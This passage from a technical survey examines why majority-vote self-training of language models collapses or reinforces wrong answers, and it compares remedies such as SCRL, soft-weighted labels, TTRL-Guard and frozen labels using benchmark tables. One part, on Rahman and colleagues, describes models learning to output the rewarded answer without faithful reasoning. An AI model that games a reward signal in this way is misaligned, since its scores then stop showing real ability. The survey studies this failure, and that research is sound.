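Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation of why the number of questions matters. The model is deliberately simple. Every question has two possible answers, yes and no, and a score z_i that sets the probability p of yes. The score has a private part and a shared part:

z_i = u_i + λv

Training on question i changes u_i, which affects only that question. The number v is shared by all questions and represents anything that moves every answer the same way, such as a preference for a particular value or format. λ is the strength of this sharing.

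With three samples per question, the average push of the majority-vote reward on a question's score is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

F is positive when yes is the more probable answer and negative when no is, so each question moves towards the answer that is already more probable. If the model gives yes a 60% probability on half the questions and no a 60% probability on the other half, the pushes on v cancel exactly.

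If v drifts slightly towards yes by chance, the questions leaning to yes move to about 65%, and those leaning to no weaken to about 55%. The formula gives the first group a push of 0.068 towards yes and the second a push of only 0.025 towards no, so the net push on v is towards yes and the drift grows. If both groups had started at 90%, a similar drift would take them to about 94% and 85%. The pushes would then be 0.050 towards yes and 0.089 towards no, and the drift would shrink. A shared bias therefore grows when the favourite answer has a probability below about 79%, and shrinks when the probability is higher.

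Training makes each question more confident, so the danger passes eventually. But each update spends its effort on a few questions out of the whole set. With N questions in the set, each private score gets only 1/N of the training signal, while v collects the signal from all of them. A larger set therefore keeps questions undecided for longer and gives the shared bias more time to grow. Ding derives a critical number of questions, and with a constant of 2.6 fitted to simulations it is

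critical N ≈ 2.6 / (λ² × ln(F* / F₀))

F₀ is the push at the questions' starting confidence, and F* is 0.096, the push at the changeover at 79% confidence. With λ = 0.1 and a starting confidence of 62%, F₀ is 0.058 and the formula gives a threshold of about 510 questions, compared with 536 in the simulations. Below the threshold, accuracy stayed close to its starting level of 80%. Above it, the model gave the same answer to every question, the majority-vote reward rose to 0.999 and accuracy fell to 50%. Doubling λ cuts the threshold to about a quarter. In the simple model, a set of questions that starts above 79% confidence never collapses, however many questions it contains.

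In Ding's simulations, the pushes from different questions cancel at the start, even in runs that later collapse. Finding unaligned errors in a few early updates therefore does not guarantee that the errors will stay unaligned.

Sharing parameters across questions can also protect the language model. If training on one question makes it surer of its existing answers to others, its confidence on those questions leaves the dangerous range sooner. In the simple model, a strong enough effect prevents collapse for any number of questions. This helps explain how shared parameters can spread both the useful gains on held-out questions and the collapse.

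Ding then trained a small Transformer to judge whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three, first briefly with correct labels and then on majority votes alone. Larger training sets and less confident starting models made collapse more likely. To test whether the shared direction was responsible, Ding ran the network on each input twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracted one score from the other, which cancels any bias towards one answer. This version never collapsed. When Ding put an adjustable bias back in, collapse returned and became more frequent as the bias grew stronger.

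Removing the bias towards one answer did not make training safe in general. Ding also tried a bonus for keeping yes and no equally common across the batch, which stopped the network from giving one answer to everything. But the network then settled on a balanced rule unrelated to the digits' sums, and accuracy still fell to chance. Wrong answers can therefore add up in a way that a check for repeated answers would miss.

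Predictions based on the network before majority-vote training ranked the riskier runs well but underestimated how often collapse happened. They matched the outcome in 71% of cases, no better than predicting collapse every time. In one setting, 17 of 42 runs collapsed even though almost no questions started in the dangerous range. The predictions hold the amount of sharing between questions fixed. That amount changed during training in some of the other networks, but this does not explain those 17 collapses. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so it is still unknown whether this mechanism causes the failures that appeared between 128 and 512 DAPO problems.

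## Which kinds of problems are most affected?

Wrong answers win the vote most often on questions that are hard for the model, but training does not always do the most damage on those questions. Wrong answers to a hard maths problem usually scatter, so the winning one gets few votes. But when a question touches on a common misconception, nearly every sample may give the same wrong answer, and the vote looks the same as it would on an easy question. Where other kinds of problems fall between these extremes depends on their difficulty, the number of possible answers, and whether the same mistake can occur in many questions.

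### Competition mathematics

The table gives the share of questions whose majority answer was wrong before any majority-vote training. The PaLM figures come from Wang and colleagues' self-consistency experiments, the Qwen3 figures from *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, and the AIME figure from Zuo and colleagues.

| Questions | Model | Samples per vote | Wrong majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school word problems | PaLM-540B | 40 | 26% |
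| AQuA, algebra word problems | PaLM-540B | 40 | slightly over half |
| MATH-500, all questions | Qwen3-4B-Base | 64 | 25% |
| MATH-500, the 134 hardest | Qwen3-4B-Base | 64 | 49% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64 | 63% |

Rows with different models are hard to compare, but both MATH-500 rows use Qwen3-4B-Base. Its majority answer was wrong on only about one in six questions outside the 134 hardest. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* also found that the share of wrong majority answers rose sharply with difficulty across its maths benchmarks.

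Vote shares vary a great deal even within one benchmark. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports results from sampling 32 solutions to each of the 83 AMC problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model. The samples were nearly unanimous on some problems and split among many answers on others. Zuo and colleagues found that the most frequent answer on AIME 2024 made up only about a sixth of the samples, so most wrong answers that won the vote there started with a small share.

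The effect of training also depends on difficulty. MATH-500 sorts its questions into five levels, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives the single-sample accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each, in percent, before and after majority-vote training on the whole benchmark:

| Level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9 | 95.0 |
| 2 | 33.0 | 88.0 |
| 3 | 36.3 | 85.0 |
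| 4 | 32.5 | 69.7 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3 | 47.0 |

In the "before" column, the model did worse on the easiest questions than on those of levels 2, 3 and 4, which would make no sense if its only problem were the mathematics. It was probably failing to finish its solutions or to state a readable answer, and training fixed that on every level. The size of the gain is therefore a poor measure of how often the majority answer was wrong, but accuracy after training does fall as difficulty rises. If the trained model gives nearly the same answer every time, as models usually do after long training on a small set of questions, then it has settled on a wrong answer to about 5% of the easiest questions and about half of the hardest.

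Hard questions can still be useful to train on. When the researchers trained the same model only on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.7% to 65.5%, compared with 73.0% after training on MATH-500 itself. The model achieved most of the gain from MATH-500 training even though the majority answers to many AIME questions were presumably wrong. Much of this was probably the same improvement in finishing and formatting answers, which a model can learn from a question even when its label is wrong. Training on MATH-500 raised AIME accuracy from 7.7% to 10.8%, compared with 15.8% after training on the AIME questions themselves.

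### When the right answer is there but loses the vote

A wrong majority does less lasting harm if the samples also include the correct answer, because some better rule might then reward it. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They sampled 64 solutions to each question in DAPO, the large collection of competition-style problems. The models were Qwen3-4B-Base and OctoThinker, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model built from one of Meta's Llama models. They grouped the questions by the size of the majority and plotted, for each size, how often the majority answer was correct and how often at least one of the 64 samples was.

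Larger majorities were more often correct, as Huang and colleagues had found on GSM8K, and accuracy dropped sharply when the majority was small. The gap between the two curves was large because on many questions at least one sample was correct but the vote selected a wrong answer. With very small majorities, the second curve fell too, because on many of those questions none of the 64 samples was correct.

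Training with an answer key would avoid reinforcing wrong answers, but it could reinforce the right answer only on problems where at least one sample is correct.

The gap overstates how much a better voting method could recover, though. If a model has a 2% chance of reaching the correct answer in any one attempt, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^64, or 73%. The question then usually counts as one that some sample gets right, but the correct answer typically has only one or two votes, and dozens of wrong answers have just as many. On a multiple-choice question, a model can also occasionally pick the right option without knowing why it is right.

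Yu and colleagues' training results give a rough idea of how much the gap hurts training. They trained both models on about 14,000 DAPO problems, once with the majority-vote reward and once with the gold reward, and then tested them on other benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-4B-Base. The last two columns give each model's gain from majority-vote training as a share of its gain from gold-reward training.

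| Benchmark | Before | Majority vote | Gold | Share of gold gain, Qwen3 | Share of gold gain, OctoThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva, quantitative reasoning | 26.0 | 35.9 | 40.1 | 70% | 58% |
| MATH-500 | 68.0 | 76.3 | 85.0 | 49% | 64% |
| OlympiadBench, maths part | 35.4 | 39.6 | 50.1 | 29% | 48% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 20.8 | 3% | 35% |

For both models, majority-vote training recovered the smallest share of the gain from gold-label training on AIME 2025, the hardest of the four benchmarks. The models trained on the same DAPO problems regardless of the benchmark, so wrong majorities on the AIME questions themselves do not explain the pattern. More likely, the votes were least reliable on the hard training problems, which a model needs for AIME. Part of the gap also comes from unstable training. Yu and colleagues report that the majority-vote run on Qwen3-4B-Base improved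 at first, then collapsed after about 50 steps.

### Questions that could go either way

Lin and colleagues suggest that the outcome of majority-vote training is least certain on problems of medium difficulty. They write that their remedy for this kind of training works best where roughly 30% to 70% of a model's initial attempts succeed. If almost no attempts succeed, there are very few correct answers to preserve, and if almost all succeed, the correct answer is at little risk of being lost.

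The arithmetic of the update gives the idea some support. If v of n samples match the majority answer, their advantages add up to v × (1 − v/n). With 32 samples, this is 2.7 for a majority of 3, 8 for a majority of 16, and 2.7 again for a majority of 29. The total is greatest when half the samples agree, so those questions move fastest, toward whichever answer wins the vote.

For a single question, however, how uncertain the outcome is depends on how varied the wrong answers are as well as on the share of correct attempts. With 64 samples, a model that is right 30% of the time will almost always lose the vote if only one wrong answer is possible, and almost always win it if its wrong answers are all different. The range that Lin and colleagues give includes both cases.

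A benchmark average is even less informative. A model that scores 50% may have an even chance on every question, or it may always solve half of them and never solve the other half, in which case the outcome on each question is already settled.

Their own results don't show larger gains in the middle range either. They tested their method on three models and four benchmarks, and in three of the twelve combinations the untrained model's accuracy was between 30% and 70%. In those three, the method beat ordinary majority-vote training by 5.2, 1.9 and 1.4 points, or 2.8 on average. In the other nine, the average gain was 3.6 points. The largest gain, 8.5 points, was for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2025, where the untrained model scored 6.4%. The claim has little support so far, but this comparison can't show that it is wrong, because AIME 2025 has 30 questions and a gain of 8.5 points is fewer than three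 of them.

### Science and multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions limit how many different wrong answers a model can give. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* includes two multiple-choice benchmarks alongside its maths competitions. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The other benchmark is the 1,351 maths questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam with up to ten options per question. The table gives single-sample accuracy in percent before ordinary majority-vote training and at the end of the run.

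| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.7 → 62.3 | 24.1 → 23.5 | 39.5 → 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5 → 70.9 | 29.6 → 28.8 | 53.6 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0 → 79.5 | 34.3 → 36.9 | 72.4 → 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 73.2 → 77.9 | 25.8 → 28.4 | 55.2 → 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.3 → 57.4 | 26.4 → 27.9 | 43.5 → collapsed |

All five models improved by 5 to 17 points on MATH-500. Their GPQA scores rose or fell by at most 2.6 points, and Zuo and colleagues also saw only a small loss there with a larger maths model.

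GPQA scores stayed flat, but the models' answers may have changed a good deal. Three of the five models started within two points of 25%, the accuracy of guessing among four options. Suppose such a model has a favourite option on each question, which it picks 40% of the time, and picks each of the other three 20% of the time. If the favourite is correct on a quarter of the questions, as it would be by chance, average accuracy is 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 20%, or 25%. If training makes the model always pick its favourite, accuracy is still 25%, but the model now gives the same wrong answer every time on three-quarters of the questions. Accuracy alone cannot show whether this happened in these runs.

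Some models did much worse on MMLU-Pro. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended at 10.9%, and at 10.8% with another method that rewards agreement. A model that chose the same letter for every ten-option question would score about the same. Both figures look like the collapse to one answer that Shafayat and colleagues saw on open-ended maths. Lettered options make that collapse easy, because "C" is a possible answer to every question. In Ding's simple model, a preference for one value across all questions is the kind of shared bias that grows when the question set is large. MMLU-Pro maths was also the largest set in these experiments, with 1,351 questions against 500 for the next largest, so the options and the number of questions may both have contributed.

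Starting accuracy does not fully explain which models improved and which got worse. Qwen2.5-3B started at 53.6% and lost almost eight points, while the maths model, with half as many parameters, started at 55.2% and gained almost eleven. The maths model's extra training on mathematical text may explain its gain.

Rahman and colleagues tested this difference directly with three subjects that were present to different degrees in the models' pretraining, the initial stage of learning from a vast body of text. Maths was common, science less so, and puzzles about graphs and grids were rare. The researchers then trained Qwen and Llama models with too few questions, with wrong labels, or with rewards computed from the model's own output. The Qwen models still improved on new questions in maths and science, but not on the graph puzzles. The Llama models did not improve in any of the three subjects.

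Rahman and colleagues gave a chosen fraction of the training questions wrong labels. This resembles training on wrong majority answers, because every sample for an affected question is judged against the same wrong answer. Once half or more of the labels were wrong, Llama trained on maths and Qwen trained on graph puzzles did clearly worse on new questions. Llama's training reward rose at almost the same rate however many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was learning to reproduce the label for each question.

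A run with only eight questions and correct labels showed the same contrast in speed. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed 302 steps to come within 1% of its highest reward on maths and 268 on science, while Llama-3.2-3B needed 55 and 61. On the graph puzzles, larger Qwen and Llama models took 150 and 29 steps respectively. The models that reached full reward quickly generalized less well to new questions. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to differences in reasoning faithfulness, meaning whether the written steps support the final answer. A model can learn to give the rewarded answer without learning any reasoning that leads to it, and it earns the same reward either way if only the final answer is scored.

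A Llama model given further pretraining on maths behaved more like Qwen, so the risk seems to depend less on the subject than on how well the model already knows it. Even a favourable subject doesn't protect a model indefinitely. The Qwen model that ended up answering 0 to everything had trained on science questions.

Majority-vote training on other subjects also improves science scores less than training on gold answers or a stronger model's answers. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems with a majority-vote reward, its score on the science and technology part of MMLU rose from 58.3% to 59.4%. With the gold reward, it rose to 73.7%. On GPQA, the majority-vote model gained 1.4 points and the gold-reward model 6.5. In a second experiment, they used 5,000 reasoning problems written by a language model. Majority-vote training left the MMLU score at 57.6%, slightly below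 the start, while training on answers from a stronger Qwen3 model raised it to 83.6%.

Majority-vote training on maths raised OctoThinker's MMLU score from 8.6% to 51.7%, compared with 62.0% for training with the gold reward. This seems to contradict the pattern above, but guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the model was usually not giving a usable answer before training. Any reward for readable final answers would help with that.

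### Logic puzzles and code

Logic puzzles can produce misleading votes even when their answers are easy to check. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* includes a test on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each of two characters is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. In one puzzle, A says "B is a knave" and B says "A and I are different". If A were a knight, B would be a knave, but then B's statement would be true, and knaves always lie. So A is the knave and B is the knight.

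A small Qwen model solved 52.1% of such puzzles before training and 48.6% after majority-vote training. Results varied by about 1.3 points from run to run, so the loss is small but probably real. When a logic solver checked the samples and those that passed got more weight in the vote, the same model reached 78.5%. The puzzles were therefore within its ability, and the majority-vote labels were limiting its accuracy.

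Two features of the puzzles could explain why voting failed. With two characters there are only four possible answers, so wrong answers are likely to match, as they are on multiple-choice questions. The puzzles also all follow the same rules, so a single habit, such as taking a character's statement at face value, would produce wrong answers to many of them, and every update would strengthen it. The experiment does not show which feature mattered more.

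Code raises a different difficulty because two correct programs rarely have the same text. A vote can instead run all the sampled programs on the same inputs and count those that produce the same outputs. Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list. Eleven of sixteen samples sort the list and take the second entry, and five remove duplicates first. On the list 9, 5, 3, all sixteen return 5. On the list 5, 5, 3, eleven return 5 and five return the correct answer, 3. The programs disagree only when the largest number is repeated, so a vote on other lists would not reveal the error.

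Programmers who work separately also tend to overlook the same cases. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs that students had written independently to the same specification. On a million test inputs, several programs failed on the same input far more often than independent errors would explain. Samples from a single language model have much more in common than the students' programs did, so they should be expected to overlook the same cases at least as often.

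Running code does not by itself make the votes better. In another experiment in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, the model could write and run programs inside its solutions to maths problems, and the vote used the results. Accuracy was lower than with ordinary majority-vote training. The researchers attribute this to the votes mixing mistakes in reasoning with mistakes in the code.

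### Common misconceptions

A popular false belief can lead a model to the same wrong answer under many wordings, whereas maths mistakes often differ from question to question. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans (2022) built the TruthfulQA benchmark to test whether models repeat such beliefs. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and superstitions, written so that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. One asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. It cannot, but GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, repeated the widespread claim that it can.

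The best model tested gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, against 94% for people. The larger models were generally the least truthful, although larger models do better on most tests. To check whether the wording of the questions was to blame, the researchers wrote trivia questions with similar sentence structure but no connection to misconceptions. The larger models did better on those.

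Lin, Hilton and Evans call such answers imitative falsehoods and attribute them to the model's training text. A language model learns to produce likely text, and a false claim is likely where people often repeat it. A bigger model learns the patterns of its training text more accurately, including the false claims people repeat. Unlike the slips of a model that loses track of a calculation, imitative falsehoods can therefore become more frequent when a model learns better from the same text.

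Two details of the benchmark make the result look somewhat stronger than it is. The researchers tried many of the questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped most of those it answered correctly, which lowered its score in particular. Also, an answer such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so a small model that says nothing useful can beat a larger one that tries to answer. But the trend also appeared in a multiple-choice version, where a model cannot decline to answer.

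Larger models need not be less truthful if people correct them. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI found that the model did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5 after pretraining, but much better after further training on human feedback, which came from outside the model. The benchmark's questions and answers have been public for years, so a recent model's high score may be partly due to their presence in its training data.

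Majority-vote training has no such outside judgement. If 85% of a model's samples support the coughing claim, the reward strengthens it, and the error can then affect answers to related questions, such as what to do during a heart attack when alone. Wrong labels add up when many errors point the same way, as they do here and did with the planted rule about solution length.

Different models can also agree on wrong answers. On the MMLU questions that Ai and colleagues selected for shared mistakes, a majority vote across four models did worse than guessing. Adding votes from other models may therefore not help when the models have learned the same error.

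*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* trained a model on 32 DAPO problems for which the majority answer was wrong, and this did not harm its performance on other benchmarks. The run comes close to a test of training on systematic errors, but the wrong answers probably had little to do with one another. Training on questions that all involve the same misconception could have a quite different effect, because what the model learned from each question would also apply to the others.

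### Weak and strong wrong majorities

A single update shows the difference between a hard question and a shared misconception. Suppose a model writes 64 solutions to a competition problem. Ten give the same wrong answer, four give the correct one, and the other 50 give various other wrong answers. Suppose also that, on a question about a misconception, 55 of 64 samples give the same wrong answer, six give the correct one, and three give something else.

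The majority-vote reward pushes the wrong answer up by about the same amount in both cases. The advantages of the samples that match it add up to 10 × 54/64, or 8.4, on the competition problem and 55 × 9/64, or 7.7, on the misconception. But correct solutions receive much more of the downward push on the misconception. There, the six correct solutions together receive −5.2, two thirds of the total. On the competition problem, the four correct solutions together receive −0.6, and almost all of the downward push falls on the other wrong answers.

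Repeated training can move problems from the left column of the table to the right one. On AIME 2025, for example, Qwen2.5-1.5B came to give the same wrong answer to a problem every time it was sampled.

| | Weak wrong majority | Strong wrong majority |
|---|---|---|
| Typical question | A competition problem beyond the model's ability | A question that touches a common false belief |
| Votes in the example: wrong majority, correct answer, other answers | 10, 4, 50 | 55, 6, 3 |
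| Rewards that match the gold reward | 50 of 64 | 3 of 64 |
| Upward push on the wrong majority answer | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Downward push on the correct answer | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| Result of a second vote | May well pick another answer | Almost certainly the same |
| Errors on other questions | Mostly unrelated in the maths sets that researchers measured | Can follow the same belief |
| Sign of trouble in the vote | Low vote share | None |

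## What stops a wrong majority from being reinforced?

Most proposed changes to the majority-vote reward rely on information from the model itself, such as the size of the majority, how often the majority answer changes, or an evaluation by a second copy of the model. These changes mainly help when votes are close or scattered. When nearly all samples give the same wrong answer, reliably correcting it requires evidence from outside the model, such as the output of a program, a formal proof or a known answer.

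Two vote counts from earlier serve as test cases. On a competition problem, 10 of 64 samples give the same wrong answer, 4 give the correct one and 50 give scattered wrong answers. On a question about a misconception, 55 of 64 samples give the same wrong answer, 6 give the correct one and 3 give something else.

### Withholding the reward from weak majorities

Under GRPO, a weak majority has more influence than its votes suggest. GRPO divides the advantages for each question by their standard deviation, so if a fraction f of the samples get reward 1, each of those samples ends up with an advantage of

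√((1 − f) / f)

Dividing each sample's advantage (its reward minus the average reward) by the standard deviation of the rewards strengthens weak majorities relative to strong ones. Suppose there are 32 samples, and each gets a reward of 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 otherwise. Each sample behind a 3-vote majority then has an advantage of 3.1, for a total of 9.3, while each sample behind a 16-vote majority has an advantage of 1.0, for a total of 16. Without the division, the totals would be 2.7 and 8, so the division raises the weak majority's influence from a third of the strong one's to more than half. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, blame this amplification for models settling early on wrong answers to hard questions.

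Selective-complementary reinforcement learning (SCRL) rewards the most common answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. Otherwise no answer gets a positive reward. SCRL also penalises an answer that has less than 12.5% of the votes if the model was more uncertain than average while writing the solutions that reached it. It measures uncertainty as the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

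On the competition problem, the leading wrong answer has only 15.6% of the votes and gets no reward. Suppose 30 of the 50 scattered answers meet the uncertainty condition. Each gets a reward of 1/64 − 1/8, or −0.11, and the other solutions get about 0. After GRPO subtracts the average and rescales, the penalised solutions have an advantage of −1.06 and the rest have +0.94. Training still reinforces the leading wrong answer, but it reinforces each correct solution equally, unless the model was unusually uncertain when writing it. Under plain voting, each solution with the leading wrong answer would have had an advantage of +2.3, and each correct solution −0.4.

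The table gives single-sample accuracy in percent after plain majority-vote training and after training with SCRL, using either 32 or 64 samples per vote.

| Model and samples per vote | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 32 | 2.6 → 8.4 | 39.4 → 41.5 | 66.9 → 68.2 | 31.6 → 29.5 | 25.0 → 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 64 | 3.9 → 7.7 | 39.5 → 41.3 | 72.8 → 73.4 | 33.5 → 29.5 | 23.5 → 24.5 |
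| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 32 | 16.8 → 26.9 | 65.7 → 66.9 | 85.7 → 85.6 | 14.5 → 41.6 | 25.5 → 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 64 | 19.0 → 22.8 | 68.1 → 68.5 | 83.4 → 86.2 | 10.8 → 43.1 | 25.5 → 26.0 |

Excluding Minerva, the average gain in each row is 1.8 to 2.8 points, mostly from AIME 2025. On Minerva, plain voting broke down with the 7-billion-parameter model, and the table gives its best accuracy before that. The smaller model did worse on Minerva with SCRL. Yan and colleagues suggest that it lacked enough physics knowledge, and that correct answers with different rounding or notation split the vote, so the thresholds withheld the reward too often.

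The penalties seem to matter more than the thresholds. For a 3-billion-parameter model with 32 samples, removing the penalties lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 8.4% to 1.2%, below the untrained model's 1.9%. Removing the thresholds lowered it to 3.9% and left accuracy on AMC about the same. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so each of these differences is about two questions or fewer.

Yan and colleagues report that nearly all the penalised answers on AMC were wrong. Rare answers usually are, but when most samples share an error, the correct answer is rare too. On the misconception question, the wrong answer has 86% of the votes and passes both thresholds. The correct answer has 9%, so the method may penalise it. The entropy condition is supposed to protect rare correct answers, because correct solutions had lower average entropy than incorrect ones (0.208 against 0.288 on AIME 2024). But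 those averages mix easy and hard questions. A model can be more certain on questions it gets right and still write its common wrong answer to a particular question with more certainty than the correct one.

### Penalising scattered votes

Yu and colleagues change majority voting in three ways. They use 16 samples per question.

1. Every distinct answer serves as a pseudo-label, and its weight rises with its vote share.
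2. If no answer gets at least 3 votes, all rewards become 0 and every solution gets an advantage of −1.
3. Each question also has a weight, which is higher if the starting model's samples agreed more. The program calculates it once, before training.

The first change softens the vote by weighting each answer according to its vote share. Take the example with nine votes for the wrong answer B, five for the correct answer A and two for C. If the weights follow a bell curve that peaks at a vote share of 1 and has a width of 0.5, the value that worked best, they are 0.53 for B, 0.30 for A and 0.17 for C. Before any rescaling, the advantage of a B sample falls from +0.44 to +0.12, and that of an A sample changes from −0.56 to −0.11. The reward still favours B, but only about a quarter as strongly, and it now penalises correct solutions less than those ending in C. With 15 votes for B and one for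 A, the advantage of the A sample is still −0.66, compared with −0.94 under plain voting.

The penalty on scattered votes may make the model surer of a wrong answer, although Yu and colleagues intend it to make the model explore other lines of reasoning. If every solution gets the same negative advantage whenever the votes scatter, a small update will on average make scattered votes less likely. The model can achieve that by becoming surer of any answer, right or wrong. On the competition problem, a vote of 16 samples would trigger the penalty about half the time.

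The method still did much better than plain voting on average. After training on the DAPO problems, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 51.0% on six benchmarks with the method, compared with 42.2% with plain voting and 51.4% with the gold reward. On the four maths benchmarks, it averaged 46.1%, compared with 40.0% and 49.0%, so the method closed about two thirds of the gap. On the science part of MMLU, it scored 80.9%, more than the 73.7% of the gold-reward model. Label quality can't explain that result, because gold labels are already correct. Yu and colleagues think that gold labels made the model specialise too much in mathematics. OctoThinker averaged 35.8% with the method, compared with 30.6% with plain voting and 39.6% with the gold reward.

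They also removed each change in turn. Without the soft weights, training collapsed and the average fell to 37.5%, slightly below the untrained model's 38.0%. Without the penalty, the average was 42.1%, about the same as plain voting. Without the question weights, it was 47.7%, and nearly all of that loss came from MMLU.

The settings matter too. The penalty worked best at a strength of 1 and much worse at 2 or 5, and a threshold of 3 votes beat thresholds of 2, 5 and 8. Yu and colleagues could compare these settings because their benchmarks have answer keys. Someone training on questions with no known answers would have to guess the settings or borrow them from another field, so tuning may still require labels even though the reward does not.

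### Intervening while the vote is changing

The flip rate measures how often a question's majority answer has recently changed, which can't be determined from a single vote. Lin and colleagues' method, TTRL-Guard, gives a question's updates less weight as its flip rate rises. While the rate is high, it also gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes. If a question's majority answer flipped often in the past and one answer now dominates, TTRL-Guard sometimes skips that question, up to a quarter of the questions at each step. It skips at random so that a question can still recover if its majority changes.

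Replacing plain majority-vote training with TTRL-Guard raised average accuracy across AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500 from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. The largest gain on a single benchmark was for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2025, from 15.6% to 24.1%. With only one of TTRL-Guard's three changes, reducing the weights of unstable questions, the model reached 23.3% on that benchmark.

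Lin and colleagues also report that the share of degraded questions for Llama fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. Elsewhere they give 53.8% for plain voting on MATH-500. The 60.2% probably also includes the marginal degraded class, which contains 6.4% of questions, exactly the difference between the two figures. The reduction is large either way, but it relies on the same measurements that don't match Llama's reported accuracy.

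TTRL-Guard's other results are less favourable. On the questions that still degraded, accuracy fell by an average of 0.75 under TTRL-Guard and 0.63 under plain voting. TTRL-Guard raised the ratio of learned to degraded questions from 0.004 to 0.03, but weight reduction alone raised it to 0.12. Preventing degradation and learning to answer new questions seem to be partly separate problems.

The flip rate helps little with the misconception question because one answer wins every vote, so the rate stays at zero. TTRL-Guard slightly reduces the weight of questions on which one answer has always dominated, but only for a limited number of steps, and it does the same to easy questions with correct answers. The correct answer also gets far less than a quarter of the votes. The table applies each rule to the two test cases.

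| Rule | Competition problem (10 wrong, 4 correct, 50 scattered) | Misconception (55 wrong, 6 correct, 3 other) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | Wrong answer gets the reward | Wrong answer gets the reward |
| Minimum vote share of 37.5% and lead of 12.5 points | No answer gets a positive reward | Wrong answer gets the reward |
| Penalty if no answer has 3 of 16 votes | Penalty on all solutions about half the time | No penalty |
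| Small reward for minorities with a quarter of the votes | No minority qualifies | No minority qualifies |

### Frozen labels and easier questions

Labels can also come from the model as it was before training. Shafayat and colleagues proposed this to prevent the model from collapsing to one answer for every question. If the program takes a majority vote once, at the start, and stores the result, the model can no longer raise its reward by changing the majority answer. Answering 1 to everything then earns a reward only on questions whose stored label is 1.

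Frozen labels also preserve the starting model's mistakes. In the experiment on 134 hard MATH-500 questions, training with current votes corrected 13 wrong majorities and turned 3 correct ones wrong. Those questions were not in the training set, but on similar training questions, frozen labels would have kept rewarding wrong answers like those 13 while protecting correct answers like those 3. In a long run that would otherwise end in collapse, protecting correct answers could matter more than fixing wrong ones.

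Shafayat and colleagues also propose training only on easy questions, meaning those where a large majority of samples agree. The labels for these questions are more reliable on average, but the model learns less from them because the update shrinks as the samples approach unanimity. The filter also keeps every question like the one about the misconception, because it selects for agreement.

Yu and colleagues compared both proposals with current majority-vote labels. The table shows average percent accuracy over six benchmarks. For the synthetic problems, which a language model wrote, the last column uses a stronger model's answers instead of gold labels.

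| Model and training questions | Current labels | Frozen labels | Easy questions | Gold or stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, DAPO | 42.2 | 43.1 | 42.8 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, synthetic | 41.8 | 41.4 | 41.6 | 53.0 |
| OctoThinker, DAPO | 30.6 | 32.8 | not tested | 39.6 |

Frozen labels helped a little on DAPO and not at all on the synthetic problems, and most of the gap to the last column remained in every row. The question weights, the third part of Yu and colleagues' own method, also come from the frozen starting model. Yu and colleagues found that these weights worked better than weights updated during training. Freezing a judgement of a question's reliability may therefore be more useful than freezing its answer, because a mistaken weight only changes the size of an update, while a mistaken label reverses its direction.

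### Second opinions from related models

A model can judge its own solutions instead of counting votes. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, tested this as one of several rewards for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO. The table gives average accuracy over six maths benchmarks and the chance that at least one of eight samples is correct, both in percent.

| Reward | Accuracy of one sample | At least one of eight correct |
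|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Model judges its own solutions | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Vote share of each answer | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Vote of two models, with soft rewards | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Gold | 38.9 | 55.5 |

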